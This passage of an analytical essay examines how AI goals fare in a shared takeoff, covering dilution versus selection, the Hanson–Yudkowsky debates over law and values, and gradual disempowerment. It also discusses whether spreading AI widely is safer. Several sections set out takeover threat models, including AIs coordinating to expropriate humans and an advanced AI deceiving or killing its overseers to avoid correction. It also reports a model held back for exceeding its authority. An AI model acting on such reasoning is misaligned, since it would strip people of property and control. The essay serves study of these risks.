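If rivals copy the team's design, its AI becomes one capable system among many, and its goals can lose influence over the future in two ways. In dilution, the AI keeps its goals but holds only a small share of the world's resources. An AI with a millionth of those resources still decides how that millionth is used, and it keeps its share as long as it grows as fast as its rivals. In selection, competition rewards some goals more than others, so AIs with less competitive goals fall behind or change, and even a very large initial share can shrink to almost nothing.

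A team facing dilution would do better with a larger share at the start. Under selection, a larger share only delays the loss.

### What selection might say about future goals

Hanson's post "Evolved Desires" (5 December 2008) divided possible futures into two kinds. Either a singleton (a power with no effective rival) chooses the future of everything, or conflicting powers each choose how to perpetuate themselves. In a competitive future, the ways that work better will come to dominate. Hanson thought that studying selection could therefore tell us what future creatures will want, and that it is very hard to forecast anything without knowing this.

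Hanson began with how much creatures care about the future. A parent shares only half its genes with a child, so selection leads it to value resources for the child half as much as resources for itself. After a generation, the parent is too old to reproduce and only its children can use the resources, so it discounts the future by half per generation. Creatures that reproduce without sex don't discount in this way, and he thought this gave them a substantial advantage when discounting matters. An AI that makes exact copies of itself would be in the same position.

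Hanson also argued that selection makes creatures cautious about risks to their whole lineage. Let *r* be the factor by which a lineage's resources grow in one period. If its final success depends on the product of many such factors, its preferences can be written as a sum over the periods:

U(*r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>N</sub>) = u(*r*<sub>1</sub>) + u(*r*<sub>2</sub>) + … + u(*r*<sub>N</sub>)

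For a wide range of final preferences U, the preference u over each step gets close to a logarithm as the number of steps grows. For example, a gamble might be equally likely to triple a lineage's resources or cut them to a quarter. Nearly every lineage that keeps taking this gamble dwindles, because one win and one loss leave it with three-quarters of what it had, even though each gamble multiplies resources by 1.625 on average.

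Hanson was replying to Carl Shulman, who expected evolved creatures to be much more willing to gamble. Shulman reasoned that a lineage wanting as much of the reachable universe as possible would value a 1% chance of taking all of it the same as a peaceful, even split among a hundred lineages. Hanson answered that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many events that could wipe out a lineage.

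Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics for repeated gambles of this kind but drew a different conclusion. A creature that wants to maximize its number of copies would place the same bets along the way as one that wants to maximize the logarithm of that number. Neither would have an advantage, because "Evolution requires visible differences of behavior on which to operate." Shulman similarly said that farsighted creatures would imitate whatever short-term preferences worked best. This technical point about risk also limits Hanson's larger project, because competition can't sort AIs by their goals if AIs with very different goals behave alike while they compete.

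### Yudkowsky's challenge

Four days later, in "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson wrote that we inherit from the past mostly a growing stock of innovations in cells, minds and economies. Competition produced most of these innovations, and they contain values as well as beliefs. He expected this process to shape the future's values, which would keep changing as the stock grew.

Yudkowsky noticed that this didn't seem to upset Hanson, and asked him to name something good that such a future would contain "even if almost no one values this good in itself". Yudkowsky argued that if there was nothing, Hanson was describing a universe empty of value, and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

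Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of changed values, he suggested that emulations might be only mildly upset at dying if other recent copies of them were still alive. He could see why they would feel this way, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

The example is convenient because having a recent copy does change what a person loses by dying. Yudkowsky was asking about the loss of things Hanson himself cared about, and Hanson didn't name anything that would survive it. Guive Assadi's paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a harder case, taken from Bostrom. Digital minds might lose the ability to have conscious experiences if consciousness doesn't help them compete, so a world economy of such minds could be enormously productive without anyone to enjoy it.

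Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. An evolutionary future need not be bad by this definition, and Assadi notes that today's world contains many good things even though evolution produced much of it. Yudkowsky's challenge therefore shows how much people could lose if competition removes humane goals, but not how likely that is.

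### The cost of spending on a goal

A simple example shows how selection could work. An AI and its rivals all earn 10% a year. The rivals reinvest everything and grow by 10%, while the AI spends a tenth of its returns on what it values, such as curing diseases, and grows by 9%. If returns compound continuously, the AI's size relative to its rivals halves in about 70 years.

The AI doubles nine times while its rivals double ten times. More generally:

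rivals' doublings needed to halve the AI's relative size = 1 / fraction of growth given up

The calendar time therefore depends on how fast the whole economy grows. The table shows how long it takes for the AI's relative size to halve, and for an AI that starts with 90% of the world's resources to fall to 10%.

| Rivals' doubling time | Relative size halves in | Share falls from 90% to 10% in |
|---|---|---|
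| 7 years (10% growth) | About 70 years | About 440 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | About 63 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | A little over 5 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | A little over a year |

In an economy that doubles every month, even a team that began with most of the world's resources could lose its position within a few years. The team's AI would still grow richer in absolute terms. While its rivals grow about a thousandfold, it grows 512-fold and can cure far more diseases than before. Its falling share becomes a problem when resources run short or when rivals use their larger share against it.

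Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, summarised a bleaker possibility from the blogger Scott Alexander. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so they might multiply until competition for resources becomes extreme. If the price of computing power rose until the thriftiest AIs could only just afford it, an AI that gave away a tenth of its income couldn't cover its costs and would shrink in absolute terms too.

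Some evidence suggests that selection is less relentless than this. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this seems to put them at an economic disadvantage. He suggests that technology now changes too fast for competition to spread the practices best suited to any one stage of it. But he expects selection to have more time to work if progress slows, so rapid change would protect odd goals only while it lasts. Rapid change also wouldn't help the AI in the example, which loses ground simply because it reinvests less.

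### A patient AI could reinvest everything

The AI in the example fell behind because it spent money straight away. If it cares about the distant future, it could reinvest everything, keep pace with its rivals and spend later. After doubling ten times, this patient AI would be 1,024 times its original size. Over the same period, an AI that spent a tenth of its returns would grow to 512 times its original size and spend a total of about 57 times its original size. Waiting therefore preserves the AI's share and gives it more to spend on its goals.

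Assadi credits Shulman with making the first argument of this kind in 2012. Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. He argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast, because they could wait to build happy worlds until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Until then, their probes would only have to carry some extra instructions. Shulman thought these might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, so when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

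The argument depends on the race ending. In an endless universe, even that tiny disadvantage would eventually be decisive, and there would never be a good time to stop reinvesting. But the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, and economic growth would also stop eventually. This limits how far a small disadvantage can set an AI back. If growth ends after 100 doublings, an AI that gives up 1% of its growth rate still has half its original size relative to its competitors. Giving up 10% would leave it with about a thousandth.

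Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied the reasoning to agents in general. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves now, whatever they eventually want to do. He concluded that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. More patient investors, for example, earn higher returns and end up with much of the wealth.

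Christiano gave two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so selection gave them direct drives to acquire resources and multiply. People plan better but can't reliably pass on their values. For example, a foundation set up for a particular purpose has to hire staff, and over the generations they pull it toward the values of the population they come from. An AI that plans ahead and copies its goals exactly would have neither problem.

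Christiano later used the term "strategy-stealing" for a related argument. Suppose AIs with humane goals control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. The humane AIs can split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rival, and each group can copy whatever the rival does to gain influence. They should expect to keep 99%. The argument is less reassuring for a small team, because a team with a millionth of the world's resources can't imitate a rival that owns chip factories.

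Patience also conflicts with some humane goals. A person who is ill today gains nothing from an AI that plans to start curing diseases in a thousand years. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, and many people would presumably still wish for help during their own lifetimes. An AI that helped them would grow more slowly, like the AI that spends a tenth of its returns. The reply therefore works better for goals about the distant future than for goals about people alive now.

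### When patience isn't enough

An AI might also have to harm people to keep up. Suppose digital workers who suffer are slightly cheaper to run, and an AI that refuses to use them has a 2% lower growth rate than less scrupulous rivals. Its size relative to theirs would then halve every 50 times they doubled. It could keep its share by using the same workers, but then it would be causing the suffering its makers wanted it to prevent, on a scale that grows with the economy. Even if it later spent everything on good causes, it couldn't undo that suffering.

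In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) considered whether good values are inherently disadvantaged in competition. This could be a problem even if people knew how to give AIs exactly the goals they intended, because AIs that pursued growth and power for their own sake might still win. One reader of the talk guessed that doing nothing about such "locusts" would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The reader thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders in space didn't have enough of an advantage over attackers.

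A patient AI has to defend everything it saves. Assadi compares a strong defensive advantage to the isolation of the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them by ship. A civilisation that became equally safe could stop competing and start spending on its goals. But if stealing resources takes less effort than protecting them, the AI has to keep putting resources into weapons and security as long as it has dangerous rivals, and it may never be able to spend safely on its goals.

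Humane goals could make defence harder, because a rival can threaten to hurt people the AI cares about. An AI that cares only about expansion doesn't have this weakness. Shulman expected the large distances between stars to help defenders, but AIs in a shared takeoff would get little of this protection because they would start on the same planet and probably use the same networks and power supplies.

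The AI's goals might also change before it can spend any resources on them. Shulman noted that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so accidental mutation is much easier to prevent than in living things. But the AI may also have to change itself deliberately to stay competitive. In the shared takeoff Hanson expected, AIs improve largely by taking in content that others have developed. He thought such content carries values, so an AI that accepts it to keep up risks importing new goals as well. If each doubling of the economy brought a 1% chance of losing the original goals, the cumulative chance would reach about half after 69 doublings, or less than six years in an economy that doubles every month.

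If checking each addition slowed growth by a tenth, the AI would lose ground as quickly as the AI that spent a tenth of its returns. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on *Why might the future be good?*, saying that the first AIs with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if one could survive as a singleton. Christiano had already conceded that values could change in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought people would probably handle it, though he was less than 90% confident.

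### What remains of the team's influence

If dilution is the only effect, the team keeps influence in proportion to its share, and even a very small share could be valuable. A millionth of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars is a hundred thousand stars. Christiano thought altruists might produce most of the future's value with only 1% of its resources, because self-interested agents have little reason to create new people or make sure they are happy. If he is right, this partly answers Yudkowsky's challenge, since a future could contain a great deal of good that only a small minority values.

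But the plan was also supposed to stop other AIs from doing harm. A millionth of the world's resources might support a great many happy lives, but it would hardly prevent rivals from using the rest to create suffering. The team's influence over what its own AI builds is therefore proportional to that AI's share of resources, but its influence over what everyone else does is close to zero.

If growth continues long enough, selection leaves the team with no lasting influence, however much it starts with. Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between competitors or a strong defensive advantage. Without any of these, he reasons, competition decides the outcome. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of being absent, given that the others are absent, should therefore put the chance of an evolutionary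 future at one in eight or more. Yudkowsky's plan would have avoided competition by creating an AI with no rivals. In a shared takeoff, the team's AI could save its resources for later, but it would still need one of Assadi's three conditions to keep them.

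## Whether Friendly AI is still needed if the takeoff is shared

A small team can control the future only if the takeoff is local, but well-designed goals may matter in a shared takeoff too. Even if one team's choice of goals has little effect, the combined goals of all the AIs could still determine whether people survive and how well they live. Hanson thought good laws would protect people in a shared takeoff almost regardless of what the AIs wanted, while Yudkowsky thought people would be safe only if the AIs wanted to help them.

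### Hanson's case for law over values

Hanson once asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop he attended, most of the two dozen experts were happy with very capable robots as long as they had the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing what matters most. He argued that someone forced to move abroad would look for a country with good jobs, cheap goods and little crime, and would hardly choose by reading a survey of people's values.

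He argued that while robots are about as capable as people, people should want robots that obey the law and make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be more like retirees choosing a country to live in, who have no skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their property. In an economy that had grown enormously, even modest savings would buy a comfortable life.

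He extended the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would be a disaster. Hanson listed three reasons to fear strangers:

- **Instinct.** Our ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew. Trade, contracts and treaties now let people with very different values live together.
- **Being outbid.** Richer strangers may buy up scarce things such as houses with a sea view. Shared values make this worse, because both groups then want the same houses.
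- **War and theft.** These are real dangers, but nations have reduced them by making commitments and monitoring one another, without first coming to want the same things.

He added that he wasn't saying people had nothing to fear from robots. He advised having people and robots live among each other, and using the same institutions to keep peace between the two groups as within each.

Humans living like retirees among AIs would be safe only if the AIs had some reason to leave their savings alone. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in December 2008. Hanson said that AIs would need property law to avoid fighting one another, and that they would find it hard to exterminate humans without damaging the institutions that enforce it. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their creations did, as a town might require of people who raise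 pit bulls.

### Why Yudkowsky feared a shared takeoff too

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had defended the easier of two claims, that no AI will pull ahead of the other AIs. Even if that is true, all the AIs together may pull ahead of humanity. People would then be like a country that can't adopt new technology and that nobody can invest in.

Economists' standard reason for optimism about such a country is comparative advantage, the theory that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that hiring someone also has costs, because the employer has to train them, watch them and check their work. An AI thinking at close to computer speed wouldn't spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a person, only to get a slow answer that was probably wrong. Hanson's retirees could still get by if Yudkowsky is right, because they already have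 nothing to sell and live on what they own.

Yudkowsky therefore also had to argue that the AIs would take people's property. He thought they would gain a great deal by writing "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system, and that they could easily agree to do so. Hanson asked why AIs that nobody had designed to be Friendly should be completely selfish.

They then disagreed about what holds an economy together. Yudkowsky thought human economies depend partly on an evolved sense of honour. In some failed states, he said, police stop buses to collect bribes, but truly selfish police would shoot the passengers and take everything, unless they expected to rob the same people again. Hanson answered that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that their cooperation would take only somewhat more policing. He suspected this disagreement explained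 why Yudkowsky feared even a shared takeoff.

Yudkowsky said he feared nearly the opposite. He expected AIs to coordinate so well that they could easily "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems." Selfish humans would cooperate badly, he argued, because they can't watch everyone who might betray them, but AIs could monitor all their investments at once and inspect the source code of their advisers.

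This is a strong reply, partly because Hanson had just suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove they would keep a promise. AIs able to do this could promise one another to rob only humans, and the robbery would then do little damage to their trust in each other.

### People who own assets but produce nothing

A simple case shows what each man's argument needs. A thousand equally wealthy AIs live under one legal system with humans, who own a fraction *h* of all assets and do no useful work. Each AI cares only about its expected wealth. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But the seizure also sets a precedent. Let *q* be the extra chance that an AI later loses everything in the same way. Ignoring the cost of the fight, the seizure pays if:

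(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) > 1, which means *q* < *h*

If humans own half of everything, the precedent protects them only if it gives each AI at least a 50% chance of ruin, whereas a 0.1% chance is enough if they own a thousandth. Law therefore protects a small share much better than a large one. A small share might be plenty, because after the economy has doubled ten times, a thousandth of it is as large as the whole economy was at the start.

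Similarly, Hanson doubted in 2008 that future creatures would enforce a system that gave most of their income to a few "ancients", but he thought they would enforce limited rights to things such as land or sunlight, to keep the peace. Even unproductive ancients would then get a tiny fraction of a vast income.

People would start out owning nearly everything, an arrangement Hanson expected AIs to reject. People would be in most danger when AIs could overturn the law and the human share was still large enough to be worth taking. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old legal system, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. If AIs can agree to cancel large claims, people will keep their small ones only if the AIs choose not to cancel those too.

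The size of *q* depends on how hard it is to organise a robbery and how likely the robbers are to turn on one another. One of Hanson's readers, who had at first doubted that law could restrain much more capable machines, worked out how these difficulties might protect people. Law is in effect a promise by nearly everyone to side with whoever is being robbed. Conspirators have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting them, and anyone who joins may be among the next victims. Neither obstacle depends on human feelings, but both are weaker if power is concentrated, since three AIs that hold half the world's power can plot more easily than a million AIs that hold the same share.

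A sharp boundary between the victims and everyone else also weakens both obstacles. If every AI expects that only biological humans will be looted, *q* is close to zero, and even a thousandth of the world's assets isn't safe. The reader therefore recommended having many kinds of robots and human-machine hybrids, with trade and friendships between them, so that nobody could easily say where the law should stop applying. Hanson's advice about living intermingled would have the same effect.

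History gives some reason to worry about such boundaries. In the 1830s, the state of Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, although the Supreme Court had ruled that the state's laws had no force there. The American army then forced the Cherokee to move west, and thousands died. The settlers kept their property rights against one another. This is one case, but it shows that a society can rob a group outside a clear boundary and keep its own institutions.

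Law has one advantage over values, because outsiders can check whether someone follows a rule more easily than what someone wants. A government can find out whether a factory gives its workers toilet breaks, but not whether the owners care about the workers. Similarly, only an AI's makers can have much idea of its values, and even they may be wrong if it is smarter than they are. But a firm told only to make cheap red paint may pollute a river in a way that no rule yet forbids.

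Law also can't entirely replace the design of goals. Another reader pointed out that engineers who can build robots that value obeying the law can presumably give them other values too. Punishment can restrain a single lawless AI, but not a majority of AIs that decides to change who the law protects. Whether a majority would do that depends on what it wants or fears.

Good goals can help even if only some AIs have them. Suppose AIs with 30% of the world's power would defend human property under any circumstances. Conspirators would then need more than 71% of the remaining power to reach a majority. If the defenders held half of all power, no majority could form against people. This protection depends on how many AIs have such goals, and a single team's AI with a millionth of the power would barely affect it. Friendly AI can therefore still be needed in a shared takeoff, even though the team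 would no longer have control.

### Losing influence without a robbery

The danger discussed so far is that AIs might break the law or conspire to change it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any conspiracy. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs do the work more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases carry less weight.

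In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AIs replace workers, most people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. States that live on oil revenue tend to respond less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be similar. An automated force might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers and police can refuse.

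Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Hanson's retirees could live with the first, and his answer to the second was to save now and keep property rights secure. He noted that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to live on, but people, unlike horses, could own shares in whatever replaced them.

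But the paper also gives reasons to doubt that property rights would stay secure. AIs might come to draft and interpret laws that people couldn't understand without an AI's help. A legislature that relied on AI advice could raise taxes on unproductive land every few years until the idle owners had to sell, without any theft or plot among the AIs. Redistribution might not solve the problem either, since people living on government payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

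This argument also challenges Friendly AI as a remedy. The drift can happen even if every AI does what its designers intended, because the designers are competing with one another. For example, each firm's AI might faithfully help it replace its staff. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Yudkowsky's standard was stricter, since a Friendly AI is supposed to care about humanity and not only about its owner's instructions. A world full of such AIs might notice the drift and oppose it, but firms would have little reason to buy them if obedient ones were more profitable.

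Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues, he argues, include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so the society they describe slides toward disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička expects the mere approach of very advanced AI to provoke conflict and political movements that could redirect or reverse its spread, a break he calls "social singularity".

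He is probably right that people would fight back, but resistance would have to come early to work. Workers can strike only while employers need them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-equipped state to predict and stop unrest before it becomes a threat. People would have many chances to organise during a takeoff that lasted decades, but if a shared economy doubled every month, they might lose most of their leverage before the next election.

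### Spreading AI on purpose

Some people have seen a shared takeoff as a form of protection and tried to bring one about. OpenAI's founders made this case in a December 2015 press release, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day. The release describes AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely." *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same wording, but the copy on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) now reads "as possible", without "safely".

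In an interview, Elon Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Sam Altman argued that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected "many, many AIs" to contain bad ones in the same way. He thought a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else was the greater danger, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

Scott Alexander disagreed a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined scientists in the 1920s who worry that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. So they design one that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household, but a mistake in building it destroys half the planet. He then described a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI carefully, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. If Dr. Good publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while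 she is still testing, so openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon AI is used.

The danger of having many groups build AI depends on whether the world could recover from a single failure. If each of ten groups has an independent 1% chance of building a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With a hundred groups, it is about 63%. In a sudden local takeoff, the first failure could leave no chance to recover. In a shared takeoff, the other AIs might contain it, as Altman hoped, but only if enough of them worked as intended and defence was not much harder than attack. Defence could be harder even if AIs protect computers and power grids well, because people are hard to protect against a new disease.

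Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI progressed slowly and remained easy to control. But he thought that in such a world one company's dominance would be an ordinary problem, and that governments could break the company up, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. This is less reassuring if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because a government that depended on AI companies for revenue would have less reason to confront them. Spreading AI among many owners would make it harder for a few to assemble a majority against everyone else. That would support Hanson's legal protection, but someone would still have to get the AIs' goals right.

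OpenAI soon wrote less about distributing AI itself and more about distributing its benefits. By June 2016 its stated mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely (OpenAI, 2016), and its later Charter also promises "broadly distributed benefits". Ilya Sutskever, the research director, gave a reason in a message quoted by Willison (2024). He argued that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In 2025 Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing its models' weights, the learned numbers that let others run them (Willison, 2025).

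People still disagree about how open AI should be. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people can't inspect or control the services they rely on. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that safety comes from correcting errors and that more researchers should be able to study the most advanced systems. Alexander's later post *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers the opposite worry, that AIs have become very good at hacking and nobody can stop criminals from using a model whose weights are public.

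### Whether the work can wait

Because Hanson had faith in ordinary institutions, he concluded in a 2017 post that society as a whole, as opposed to the people building AI, had only one main reason to worry about controlling it now, besides the chance of a sudden local takeover. That reason was the wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, which he thought would be very hard and not obviously worth the effort.

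His comparison of AIs with other people's firms rests on the owners' incentives. Firms and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, but none has destroyed the world. A firm's owners try to keep control of it because otherwise they lose their investment and may have to pay for the damage. He expected AI developers to have the same incentives. He also expected them to learn more from real systems than from speculation, and thought friendlier AIs could help to control the others.

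This works for accidents that harm the owner. It works less well for gradual disempowerment, because a firm that replaces its workers keeps the savings and suffers almost none of the harm from everyone's weaker position. It also says little about the danger Yudkowsky raised in 2008, that AIs might jointly stop respecting human property. Hanson knew that some people had this worry. In a poll he ran soon afterward about why AI risk might be a priority, he listed the collapse of property rights as an answer, alongside takeover by a single AI and a future with bad values.

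He had never wanted the work to stop. In 2008, and again later at Jane Street, he told Yudkowsky that someone should be making such plans "even if the chances of it happening are rather small". He worried that the subject would draw too much attention away from other problems, and said he felt the same way about global warming. He also asked whether Yudkowsky could put off his thinking until the problem appeared, since finding an answer now to something so unlikely would take a lot of resources.

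If a local takeoff lasted a week, work on Friendly AI could not wait until it began. A shared takeoff would probably give researchers time to study early AIs and correct some of their mistakes. Waiting to settle the law on how AIs must treat people is riskier, because people will have the most say over it while the economy still needs human workers.

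## How a small team could matter without a sudden local jump

If many AIs share the world, a team whose AI stays small needs another way to influence the rest. It could persuade other projects to use its method, turn a moderate lead into dominance, pool interests with its rivals, work through a state or a large company, or build a limited AI solely to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Each route replaces the assumption of a sudden local jump with a different one, and some of these assumptions are nearly as demanding.

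### Persuading other projects to use the team's method

A team that finds a way to keep an AI's goals stable could give the method away. If other developers adopt it, the team affects every AI they build with it, even if its own AI never becomes powerful. The team doesn't need a lead, but the method has to take few resources to use and fit the designs that other developers already have. Leaks, which would ruin an attempt at dominance, would help spread the method, as would the convergence on shared designs that Hanson expected.

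Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed this in December 2008, under Hanson's post "Friendly Projects vs. Products". Hanson distinguished how the winners of a race to build AI will treat the losers from whether the AI will cooperate with its makers or rebel. Yudkowsky said rebellion was his main concern. Hanson thought developers already had fairly strong reasons to prevent it, and would fail mainly by overestimating how well they controlled their AIs. He said that if they all agreed the problem was very serious, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow down enough to keep track of progress. Designing and advertising a solution was one way to convince them, but he thought prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, might work better.

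On this view, most of the danger comes from the most overconfident developers. In the earlier example, a hundred groups each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the team's method cuts that chance to 0.1% and every group adopts it, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to about 10%. If ten groups refuse, it falls to about 17%, and those ten contribute slightly more than half of the remaining danger.

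Yudkowsky replied that persuasion would fail without new mathematics, because even cautious people wouldn't know how to build an AI that keeps its goals through a billion rewrites, or which goals to give it. He called this "a win-or-fail math problem" and admitted he didn't have the answer. Hanson asked why persuasion wouldn't be enough, since the people convinced would then work on the mathematics too and wait until they had it. He added that avoiding standard credentials was about the worst strategy for convincing a wide audience.

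Yudkowsky doubted that credentials would help. The day after Hanson's post, he gave the example of Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular nanotechnology and was told by critics to come back with technical details or a PhD. Drexler spent six years producing both, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, the critics didn't change their minds. Yudkowsky said that only the support of famous people seemed to have made his own institute more credible.

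Hanson had also asked why testing an AI near human level would reveal nothing about its values later on. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat in September 2021, contains a fuller answer than Yudkowsky gave at the time. He imagined training a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts. If its developers then made it far smarter without retraining it, it would probably work out the right answer from the arithmetic it used everywhere else. He likewise expected that training would remove only the kinds of manipulation people can recognise, and that a smarter version of the AI would find others. He thought people couldn't correct it by then, because it could deceive or kill them first. One of the anonymous guests thought that such basic faults would show up earlier, in systems weak enough to fix, and this is still the main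 point of disagreement.

Another participant, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposed a standard that could suit a small team well. Hardware would run AI software only after checking a mathematical proof that the software stays within safe limits. Such proofs may be hard to find, but checking them takes little computation. A 500-line program can quickly verify all 38,000 theorems in MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics. Yudkowsky asked what exactly would be proved. People can prove how large the rounding errors in a neural network are, but such a proof doesn't show what the AI is trying to do.

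By 2026 many developers agreed that the problem was serious, so Hanson's prediction about what they would do is now easier to judge. In September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist also worried about losing control, but said the company was pursuing recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

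This agreement has produced some caution. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority. But before the end of the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, the latest frontier model was a successor, GPT 6.2 Astra. Developers who believe in the danger seem willing to delay a release, but not to drop out of a race with others they trust less. Hanson therefore seems to have expected too much from agreement alone. A method that needed few resources would help more, because developers could use it without falling behind, but nobody has yet found one that guarantees an advanced AI's behaviour.

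### Turning a moderate lead into dominance

A team might not need to outgrow the world if a lead of a year or two is enough to dominate it. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued from history that the necessary lead is 0.3 to 3 years. He thought a country technologically thirty years ahead of its competitors could have conquered the world during or after the Industrial Revolution, though perhaps not before, and he expected the necessary lead to shrink as progress sped up. Companies today often have leads of a few months or years, so one might keep its lead into the takeoff.

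In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which is a three-year lead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the others need less than four months to find 300 ideas. To dominate by his standard, the leader would need 3,000 ideas, or thirty years' worth at the old pace. That number stays the same however fast everyone works, so a general speed-up brings the leader no closer to it.

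Kokotajlo compared two projects that use only their own ideas to identical cars speeding up on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. The lag formula describes this situation, in which a faster takeoff does help the leader. But if the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

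This correction is especially damaging for a small team that, like Yudkowsky's, gets most of its progress from other people's published work.

One reader suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, so secrets would last longer relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help but wasn't sure it would help enough. He still thought a single corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A company could do that much of the research, but it would be larger than a small team.

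A project that keeps its innovations to itself gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Investors can cover the loss for a few years in an ordinary economy. If the economy doubles every few months, investors who were rich at the start may soon be unable to match competitors who sell their products and reinvest the profits. The project could sell its AI's services and keep the design private, but then it needs customers, data centres and staff, and becomes an ordinary large company.

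### Pooling interests with rivals

In a 2008 post, Hanson thought AI projects could avoid a damaging race by merging, sharing information or buying shares in one another. He compared this to Imperial, a board game about the First World War in which the players are bankers who lend money to the warring nations. Whoever has lent a nation the most controls it, so a player whose nation faces an attack can either fight or buy control of the attacker.

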